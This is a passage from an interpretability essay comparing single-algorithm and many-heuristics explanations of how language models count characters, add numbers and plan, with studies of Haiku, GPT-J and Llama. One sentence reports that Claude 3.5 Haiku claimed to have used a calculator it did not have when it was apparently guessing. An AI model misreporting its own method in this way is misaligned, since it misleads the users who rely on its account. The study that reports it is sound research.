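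In practice, interference makes these weights hard to read. Because feature directions overlap, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight has no effect on the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many involved unrelated concepts. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the most extreme positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. (Some of these pairs might be active together in rarer text.)

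One way to filter out interference is to average over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

The a's are the features' activations, and E is an average over the data. The formula made the game-name feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it also gave some tiny weights high scores because the features were often active together. It also hides connections in which one feature reliably switches another off, because the two are rarely active together. One example is the switch that stops Haiku from saying it can't answer.

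Simple averages can also give a value that never occurs. In the squaring example, the slopes 5 and 15 average to 10, but every slope in that layer is odd. Dunefsky and colleagues note that averaging also loses information about which connections matter on a particular prompt.

Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed weights between only those features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. Most of the connections now made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This is the best available test of whether the many rules appeared only because researchers had looked at one prompt at a time, and the rules were still there. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. The researchers call the result a "Graph of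 Heuristics", meaning that the rules build on one another in stages.

The result weakens the view that addition looks piecemeal because it is traced one prompt at a time. It doesn't rule out the other sources of fragmentation, because the parts are still transcoder features.

Researchers can also use one graph to form a hypothesis and test it on many prompts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* does this for a reasoning model that often writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The researchers trained transcoders on the difference between its MLP layers and those of the model it was fine-tuned from. On one competition problem, the graph for "Wait" contained features that promote hesitation words and others that respond to the prompt's formatting. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar.

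They then selected all 5,623 features of these two types by fixed criteria and removed them. On reasoning benchmarks, the frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. The pattern from one prompt therefore holds much more widely, though part of the drop is unsurprising, since 4,812 of the features were chosen because they promote hesitation words. Removing all the features at once also can't show whether they are thousands of separate rules or fragments of one tendency to hesitate.

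### What a graph for one prompt can establish

Researchers who build attribution graphs have not claimed that the graphs describe a model's behaviour on every input. Ameisen and colleagues write that the ideal is a circuit that holds globally and that their work falls short by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. It would be a mistake to treat a collection of such graphs as an inventory of a model's mechanisms.

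Different graphs can also reflect real differences in how a model works. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms operating in parallel on almost every prompt, and they found that Haiku sometimes handled similar-looking tasks in different ways. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph suggested it was guessing. Averaging over the two prompts would have obscured that difference.

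## The view that both descriptions are true of the same network

A list of rules may describe in fine detail what a single algorithm describes more coarsely, so the list need not be either a discovery about the model or a product of the tool. In the same way, the units wheel of a mechanical calculator is a single wheel with ten teeth. On this view, choosing between "one algorithm" and "many rules" is partly a matter of choosing the simpler description.

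The view applies only to lists that are faithful, which for Olah means that they follow the model's real steps. Researchers can learn true things from a faithful list even if it is needlessly complicated, though he calls the extra complication a tax on understanding. Changing the level of detail cannot make an unfaithful list accurate. Olah thinks faithfulness is probably a matter of degree.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

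The most detailed case for the view comes from the task of predicting line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, which is common in emails, source code and court rulings. A model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, subtract the count from that width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. Tokens do not come with character counts, so the model has to work out all these quantities.

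Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in wrapped prose. They tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and at every width Haiku predicted the breaks well by the third line.

They began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of the features respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count rises, and two or three features are usually active together. On their own, these features look like a list of ten range rules.

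The researchers then averaged Haiku's activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features are spaced along this curve. Rebuilding the activations from those features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature. The features and the curve therefore describe the same activations.

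Haiku also uses this representation. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one test text with a limit of 50 characters per line, the last line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether Haiku broke the line.

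At the line-break tokens, Haiku represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve. Some attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two curves. An attention head gives each earlier token a score that determines how much it copies from that token, and a learned matrix combines the activations at the current and earlier tokens into that score. In a boundary head, the matrix twists the curves so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

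A simplified version shows how the two descriptions of a boundary head are related. Suppose that counts and widths both lie on a circle, with each extra character adding an angle θ, and that the head rotates one circle by ε characters. Its score for count i and width k is then

cos(θ(k − i − ε))

If the count and the width each have ten features, a list of feature interactions contains 100 weights. All 100 are correct and follow from this formula.

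### What the curve explains

Someone with only the 100 weights could predict the head's scores but would not know why the weights had those values. The geometric account explains why one head works at so many widths, since a single twist moves the whole curve. It also explains why Haiku uses a curve rather than a straight line. On a line, 150 distinguishable counts would need either very large activations or very small gaps. A linear operation can only stretch or shift a line, so comparing count with width would give a score that kept rising instead of peaking near the limit.

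Neighbouring features also point in similar directions, more distant ones point partly in opposite directions, and still more distant ones point in somewhat similar directions again. In a list of features, this pattern looks like unexplained interference. Gurnee and colleagues show that it appears whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions.

The geometric account also led to a successful prediction, which is better evidence for it than its neatness. A single boundary head produces nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, because its output lies almost on a straight line. After finding one such head, the researchers predicted that others would supply the missing curvature. They then found heads with different offsets whose combined output separates all the values in the relevant range.

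Gurnee and colleagues think that the feature list may be a true description of the computation, but that stopping there leaves people with a needlessly complicated understanding of it. They call this a "complexity tax". They also needed the list to find the curve. Their first attempts, with probes and patching alone, failed because they were looking for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly. For steps that depend on meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they found no geometric account and relied on features throughout.

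The list of ten features is not arbitrary either. Dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so this curve did not keep absorbing more features as dictionaries grew, which the theory of tiling suggests could happen. Some features did split, however. Three cover roughly the same 20 to 45 characters, but one of them responds more strongly on long lines and another at positions near the limit.

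Some of the fragmentation is in Haiku itself. Several attention heads in the first layer estimate the count together, each specializing in a different stretch of the line. These heads are parts of the model, so no dictionary created that division. Roughly, a head multiplies a number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97. "Haiku counts the characters" is therefore a fair summary, though a more detailed description is that Haiku adds up several rough estimates.

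### Two algorithms that became one

Research on modular addition went through a similar change in level of detail. In this kind of addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition where sums wrap around at 59. The networks represented the numbers as points on circles. On each circle, the number a lies at an angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 1/59 of a full turn.

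Earlier research had found networks that add the two angles and read off the number at the resulting angle. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Each possible answer c receives the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Adding the angles requires multiplication, which an attention layer can perform.

When the researchers held attention constant, the network used a different method, which they named Pizza. It finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score becomes

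|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two points move apart. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are 8 and 10, but the midpoint on this circle does not distinguish them. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

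| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the two points by | adding their angles | taking their midpoint |
| Distance between the two numbers | does not affect accuracy on one circle | brings accuracy to zero at certain distances on one circle |
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in each number (1 is identical) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy when researchers keep only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

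On this evidence, Zhong and colleagues concluded that similar networks can learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem allows several small remainders to represent one large one. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.

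A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but circles can serve a similar purpose. Each neuron in the first layer is active for numbers that are close together on one circle, a group the researchers call an approximate coset. The groups from different circles overlap at the correct answer.

A few circles are enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the wrong ones. For example, the simpler Clock formula can be applied to three circles from Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, on which consecutive numbers are 17, 3 and 44 places apart. The second circle alone gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994. Adding the scores from all three circles gives the correct answer 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the number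 at which sums wrap around. The networks they trained followed this pattern, whether they used Clock, Pizza or MLP layers alone.

They also found that most first-layer neurons in all these networks follow the same formula. A neuron's input is the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in the first number and one in the second. An analyst who plotted one neuron for all 3,481 pairs of numbers might report that it fires for an odd-looking set of answers, and doing this for hundreds of neurons would produce hundreds of such rules. The rules could all be accurate, but a frequency and two shifts would account for most of each plot. This is probably the clearest example of a long list of narrow rules that is also one general algorithm.

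However, the unification is partly a matter of definition. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract procedure to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. By their theorem, any neuron with this wave shape is active on an approximate coset, so the informative findings are that the neurons have this shape and that a few frequencies are enough. The Pizza network still fails on opposite numbers when only one circle remains, while the Clock network does not, so anyone who needs to predict that failure has to treat them as two algorithms.

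### Whether a list of heuristics is explanation enough

*Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a fine-grained description can be true, it may be all researchers need. The essay defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data and whose output later layers can use. On this view, heuristics would carry out any planning or search in a network.

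The essay's author accepts that there may be many good ways to break a computation into heuristics. A breakdown is good enough if it is faithful to the computation, leaves nothing out, includes nothing unnecessary and makes sense to people. It would then not matter whether its units are the smallest possible or the model's "true" features. By this standard, the splitting of SAE features matters only if it makes the explanation wrong or hard to follow.

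The author also says the hypothesis's main weakness is that a large enough bag of heuristics can describe anything, so the hypothesis is compatible with any behaviour a future model might show. The author considers it easier to test the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the breakdown into heuristics. A commenter replied that this does not follow, because every logic gate in a computer is simple, yet nobody can understand the computer from its gates. The author answered that researchers would rarely need to think about so many heuristics at once, and that automated labelling would help.

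The line-break study gives the commenter's view some support. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell them apart by reading the text that activated them. They understood the features only after testing them on specially constructed text. An explanation also has to cover how the parts work together, and a short account of that may be what people mean by an algorithm.

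The discussion under the essay came close to that conclusion. It concerned ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was unusually accurate at a shift of 13, the most common one, but it also did better on small shifts than on large ones. One participant took the advantage on small shifts as evidence of a noisy general procedure. The author suggested that the model might instead have separate rules that turn a into b, b into c and so on, and be able to chain only a limited number of them. This would also make small shifts easier, and the author accepted that such a set of rules might count as an algorithm.

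Ablation could help distinguish these accounts, as with the three adding machines, because removing a separate rule that maps a to b should cause errors only in words whose decoding needs that step.

### When the descriptions make different predictions

Two descriptions at different levels of detail conflict only where their predictions differ. The ten features and the curve predict almost the same activations, so measuring those activations gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. The broader claim that Haiku counts characters leads to a separate prediction, which fails in one case.

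Gurnee and colleagues put the characters "@@" into their test text without changing the length of the line. This disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break, though it would not have affected a procedure that only counted characters. In records of changes to source code, "@@" marks a point from which a count may need to start, and some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break. They also tried 180 different two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly code symbols, had a large effect. The short description therefore works for ordinary prose, but an accurate one has to include these exceptions.

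Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness means anything beyond getting such predictions right. In a discussion of the XOR network that a cross-layer transcoder had turned into a lookup table, one participant cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers behind the experiment replied that two models could multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An explanation of one would be false of the other, even though their outputs would always agree.

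Much of the disagreement disappears if the predictions include the effects of intervening inside the model. Repeated addition multiplies 7 by 12 by going through 12, 24, 36 and so on, while the school method adds 14 and 70. Looking for the 14 and changing it would give different results in the two models. Blocking the intermediate values in the XOR network reveals the lookup table in the same way. The harder cases are explanations that disagree about the mechanism but still pass the intervention tests.

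### Conflicting explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found such cases in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests, by analogy with statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values.

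Under one definition, two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition excludes pairs that differ only in level of detail, so the view that both descriptions are true cannot resolve the conflict.

The researchers tested two common strategies. In the first, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what its neurons compute. In the second, they propose an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They check a match by using activation patching on those neurons to see whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm.

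XOR can illustrate the test. Suppose the proposed algorithm first computes "at least one is true" and "both are true", and answers yes if the first holds and the second does not. With two false inputs, the answer is no. If the experimenter then copies in the values of the neurons for "at least one is true" from a run with one true input, the answer should change to yes. But a network can also compute XOR by checking for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which involves different intermediate values.

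Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. They tested only two candidate algorithms, and each achieved a perfect score in more than one place in the network. Searching for circuits first also left multiple explanations, because several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error and each allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons.

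This result means that anyone who claims "one algorithm" and "many rules" are both true of a network has to test each description and also show how one translates into the other, because two conflicting descriptions can each pass their own tests. Gurnee and colleagues provided such a translation when they located the ten features on the curve and rebuilt the curve from them. Nobody has provided a comparable one for most published lists of heuristics.

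It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests could rule out a wrong explanation. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more neurons that a proposed algorithm might appear to fit.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could stop looking for a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the model's behaviour. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Even under the most permissive response, two rival explanations are worth comparing, because if they predict different results for an intervention, running it would show that at least one of them is wrong.

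## Addition: one rotation or many rules

Two studies of how GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B add numbers reached conflicting conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in both models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that both models use the Clock algorithm, which adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. It draws the same conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama 3 8B model that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

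The two groups gave the models slightly different tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and told GPT-J and Pythia to output only a number. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of these sums right, GPT-J got 80.5% and Pythia got 77.2%. Pythia got only 30% right in the heuristics study, which allowed larger numbers and gave no instruction, so it is better at adding small numbers than that study suggests.

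### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at how GPT-J represents a single number. They ran the model on every number from 0 to 360 and searched the residual stream after the first layer for repeating patterns. The clearest ones repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, there was also a component that grew roughly in a straight line. They combined these patterns in one formula for the activation on a number a:

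h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C converts the nine quantities in the brackets into an activation vector. A helix combines a circle with a line, and this one has four circles that share one line. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 sits at the same point as 7 and 17. On the circle with period 2, it shares a point with all the other odd numbers, and on the circle with period 100, it is a little over a third of the way round.

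The researchers included period 100 partly because the pattern was strong and partly because people count in tens. The period-2 pattern disappeared when they added 361 to their sample, so they treat this first analysis as preliminary and rely on activation patching.

For the patching test, they took a prompt a + b and a second prompt with a different first number. They ran the second prompt, replaced the activation on its first number with the helix's approximation for a, and measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to a + b. For comparison, they also inserted the real activation and two other nine-part approximations, a polynomial and one that kept the nine principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

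| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, more than the principal components had, even though they preserve more of the activations' variation. GPT-J's later layers therefore seem to depend specifically on the periodic patterns. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it can fit any data. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

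Storing numbers along a straight line would require extreme precision, though it might seem simpler than using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997 and added positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Circles tolerate more noise because neighbouring numbers are far apart on the circles with short periods.

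### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, as a sequence of four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into logits.

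Their main evidence for the middle of this sequence is that a helix for the sum closely describes the activation at the last position. At some layers, inserting this nine-part description restored the right answer better than inserting 27 principal components did.

They then found that patching in 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching in all of them. Eleven of the 20 carry the helices for a and b, five write the helix for the sum to the output, and four do some of each. Among the MLPs, 11 accounted for 95% of the effect. The earlier MLPs affect the answer mainly through later layers, while the later ones act more directly on the logits. The researchers therefore describe layers 14 to 18 as building the sum and layers 19 to 27 as reading it.

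Even fewer neurons are necessary. With 4,587 neurons intact, about 1% of the total, and all the others set to their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons with one formula:

N(a, b) = sum over t = a, b and a + b of [c·t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 of k·cos(2π(t − d)/T)]

The strengths c and k and the shift d can differ from term to term, which gives 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with this formula's values, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mostly on the terms for a and b, and later ones mostly on the terms for a + b.

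### The same rotation, neuron by neuron

Nikankin and colleagues plotted neurons one at a time, so it helps to work out what their method would show if a model really did use a Clock. Suppose the model has already built a helix for the sum, and its later layers read that helix with simple invented units of this form:

ReLU(cos(2π(a + b − d)/T) − 0.85)

The cosine is 1 when the sum equals d or differs from it by a multiple of T. The unit responds only when the cosine is above 0.85. On a circle with period 10, the cosine is already down to 0.81 one number away from d, so the unit responds only to sums with the same last digit as d. On a circle with period 100, the cosine is still 0.88 eight numbers away and drops to 0.84 at nine, so the unit responds to 17 consecutive sums, and to those sums plus or minus 100.

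| Period T | Shift d | Sums that activate the unit | What an analyst might call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | odd numbers | remainder rule |
| 10 | 5 | numbers ending in 5 | digit-pattern rule |
| 100 | 65 | 57 to 73, and 157 to 173 | range rule |

All three units respond to 28 + 37, and together they favour 65. Their rules represent three of the five types of heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued. Other settings give other rules. A unit with a period of 100, a shift of 64.5 and a cut-off of 0.95 responds exactly when the sum has a 6 in the tens place. A unit that reads the helix for the first number, *a*, instead of the one for the sum produces rules about that number, such as "the first number is even".

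The period-100 unit looks less like a range rule because it has a second band, but it could still pass the heuristics study's 60% threshold for matching a neuron to a rule. When the numbers being added are from 0 to 99, about 65% of the unit's strongest responses are to sums between 57 and 73, because fewer pairs add up to the higher band. A neuron that responds only to results from 150 to 180, like the one in Llama 3 8B, would also have to take input from the linear part of the helix or a circle with a longer period.

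A readout with one unit for every position on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 would have 117 units. An analyst could write a correct rule for each unit, but a single formula with two settings, T and d, generates all 117 rules. The plots therefore cannot show that a model adds with separate heuristics, and neither can the ablations in the heuristics study.

This doesn't mean that the Clock account is right, because training could also have produced 117 independent detectors with the same plots. A detector for numbers ending in 5 repeats every 10 numbers by definition, so finding a period of 10 in a neuron does not prove that the model rotates anything. The 75% result for Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron formula has the same limitation. The Clock account adds that the patterns arise because the units read one representation of the sum, which earlier layers computed by adding angles.

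### What the Clock account leaves unexplained

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the step in which GPT-J adds the angles. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity, which for two angles x and y is

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The right-hand side multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. A neuron in GPT-J can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and pass it through a fixed curve, so the model would have to approximate each product with several neurons. The researchers could not isolate this computation. They know what layers 14 to 18 receive and roughly what they produce, but a large set of rules could also turn the helices for 28 and 37 into the helix for 65. This gap is serious because a rotation and a bag of heuristics would differ in exactly this computation.

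The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition. It represents the input numbers as helices, but a helix for the sum has less effect on its answers than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm because its MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. They also note that the neurons plotted in the heuristics study of Llama 3 8B look different from those they found in GPT-J.

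The helix doesn't capture all of GPT-J's representation of numbers either. The principal components have a larger effect than the helix for multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16), division by 5 and the simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may use additional structure for these tasks. Numbers from 100 upwards also seem to occupy a different part of the activation space, so an analysis of inputs below 100 may not apply to larger ones.

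Nikankin and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of the trigonometric account, which came from a study of models with extra training in addition. They called these periodic patterns, known as Fourier features, "only a partial view" of arithmetic. They think models also use many other features, as well as heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. Their view allows for helices, but not for helices alone explaining how a model gets its answers. They also drew on all four operations, while the detailed case for the Clock concerns addition.

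*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports Fourier patterns in the number representations of all the language models it examined. Only some combinations of training data, architecture, tokenizer and training method also arranged the numbers so that a linear classifier could separate them. Two models with similar patterns can therefore differ in what their later layers can easily read from the number representations.

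### Carries and separate digits

Another possibility is that a model adds in steps that resemble the schoolbook method. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for such steps in the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions. He trained linear probes on the residual stream at each of the 32 layers and found that different kinds of information became readable in order:

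- By layer 14, probes could distinguish a + b, b + a and a + a almost perfectly, even in four-digit problems after training on two-digit ones.
- Probes for carries began to improve around layer 14 and were almost perfect by layer 19.
- Probes for the sum improved sharply around layer 16 and were almost perfect from layer 19.
- Probes for the separate digits of the sum became reliable only in the last few layers, after about layer 28.

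Yan also applied the model's output step to the middle layers, a technique called the logit lens, and found that the right answer first became the top prediction somewhere between layers 23 and 31. He concludes that the model computes its answers and does not simply recall them, but acknowledges that this does not show that it follows a human algorithm.

A linear probe can work out a carry by itself, so the carry result isn't direct evidence that the model uses a carrying procedure. A carry occurs when two digits add up to at least ten, and a linear probe can test for this because it adds weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If the two digits are readable at the last position, the probe may succeed even if the model never computes a carry. The timing fits this explanation, since attention heads copy the numbers to that position at about layers 15 and 16. Each probe for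 the sum had to choose between only ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, so the last digit was enough.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, provide causal evidence that Llama 3 8B handles the digits of a sum separately. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one place, such as the units. They then ran 347 + 231 (= 578) but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (= 773). The model answered 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, swapping the neurons for one place changed only that digit of the answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

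On average, these groups of neurons include about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, so they are much less compact than the word "circuit" suggests. The main experiments avoided sums with carries. When the researchers copied units-digit activations from a sum with a carry, the model tended to change the units digit without adding one to the tens. They infer that some other mechanism handles carries.

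Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of these digit circuits. In a small sample, they found a units neuron for even results and a hundreds neuron for results from 900 to 999. They conclude that heuristics and a structured procedure are compatible. However, they compared plots by eye, and, as with the invented Clock units, plots alone can't show whether a neuron belongs to a larger procedure.

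### Evidence from wrong answers

A model's mistakes can help rule out some procedures. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Failing to carry would explain the answers that are ten too low, but then these errors should be more common when the units digits add up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such difference. They attribute the errors to the readout instead, because the model's final logits rise and fall with a period of ten and so give high scores to answers ten away from the right one.

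This result counts against the schoolbook procedure but not against heuristics, because a model that combined reliable last-digit rules with imprecise range rules would make the same mistakes.

Errors in longer sums look different. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes an earlier study of ten-digit addition in which individual digits were often off by one, mostly where the columns to the right only just produced a carry or fell just short of one. A noisy continuous quantity would produce this pattern, because the noise would sometimes push it across the carry threshold. But models usually write such long numbers in several tokens, so they may add 28 and 37 differently.

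Bolton and colleagues tested whether the same explanation works for multiplication, using 16,991 problems. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, it fitted the errors worse than a flat line. But when this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For example, it might write a 4 or an 8 instead of a 6, but rarely a 5 or a 7. The model seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

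Either a separate circle for odd and even or a set of parity rules would explain this, and the researchers did not look inside the model. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model of similar size. The Llama and Gemma models were also much less accurate, so they may have been close to guessing on the harder problems.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

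Questions about the calendar provide the most direct test of the two accounts together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round the circle on which it represents months.

To show this, the researchers found a small subspace of the residual stream that contains the result and copied its contents between prompts. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. The model distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Even when the model had named the wrong month, this method recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

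The sum appears in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in that layer's MLP, about 0.2% of the total, write strongly to the subspace for the result. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on written sums from 95% to 24%. When they kept these 28 and set all the other neurons in the MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the 28.

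Each neuron responds with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to directions with the same period. For example, one neuron responds to the sum of an odd number and an even number, and another to the sum of two even numbers. Removing only these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. An analyst who plotted these neurons could easily describe them as remainder rules.

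But the neurons with the same period also work together in a way that a list of rules would not capture. Each neuron writes an arrow in a fixed direction on its circle, with a length that depends on the input, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer. If the sum is 22, for example, the answer lies at 144 degrees on the circle with period 5. Two hypothetical neurons with arrows at 90 and 180 degrees could reach it with lengths of 0.59 and 0.81, although neither arrow points at a whole number. The information is in the relative lengths of the arrows, so asking which answers each neuron promotes would give a poor explanation.

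The gated MLP may also supply the multiplication that the Clock needs. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons respond to one number through one input and to the other number through the second input, then multiply the two responses. Feucht and colleagues think this helps the model combine the numbers, as the trigonometric identity requires. In written sums, though, all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both inputs, so the products are not cleanly separated, and the study does not show that the neurons carry out the identity.

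Other results also show that this account is incomplete. The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answer by moving its activations round them, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The 28 neurons did worst when both numbers were large, probably because the selection missed some neurons with long periods. The ablation tests left all the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons are not enough to add by themselves. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 into February.

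For Llama 3.1 8B, these results favour a shared adder over separate rules for each kind of question, since the same small group of neurons produces a sum that the model then uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain arithmetic. They are weaker evidence about the thousands of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued in Llama 3 8B, most of them in later layers. It is still unclear whether those later neurons take a finished sum as input or help to complete it. To find out, researchers would have to change the sum on the circles and check whether the later neurons all respond as if the model had been given different numbers.

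## Planning: one plan variable or many word-specific features

With addition, researchers know which quantities a carrying procedure or a rotation would have to compute, so they can look for them. Planning has no such checklist. When a language model writes a line of verse that arrives neatly at a rhyme, the claim that it planned the line could mean several things:

- The model has a plan. Some internal representation of the coming rhyme word affects the words that lead up to it.
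- The model has a plan format. It stores every intended word in the same way, so "rabbit" and "green" are two values of one variable and the same later machinery can use either.
- The model has a planning procedure. One set of operations proposes, extends, compares and discards plans, whatever the target.

A network could plan without a common format if training built a separate mechanism for each word. A common format also doesn't require search, because the context could trigger a word that the network then stores in the usual place.

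A feature dictionary can hide these differences. Suppose a network stores the word it is heading for as fifty numbers, and later layers read those numbers through one matrix M. A sparse dictionary has the same reason to list words here as it had to list animals for the drawing network, so with 5,000 possible end words it could contain 5,000 features. The connection from a planned word v to the feature that makes the model say v would have the weight

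eᵥ · (M dᵥ)
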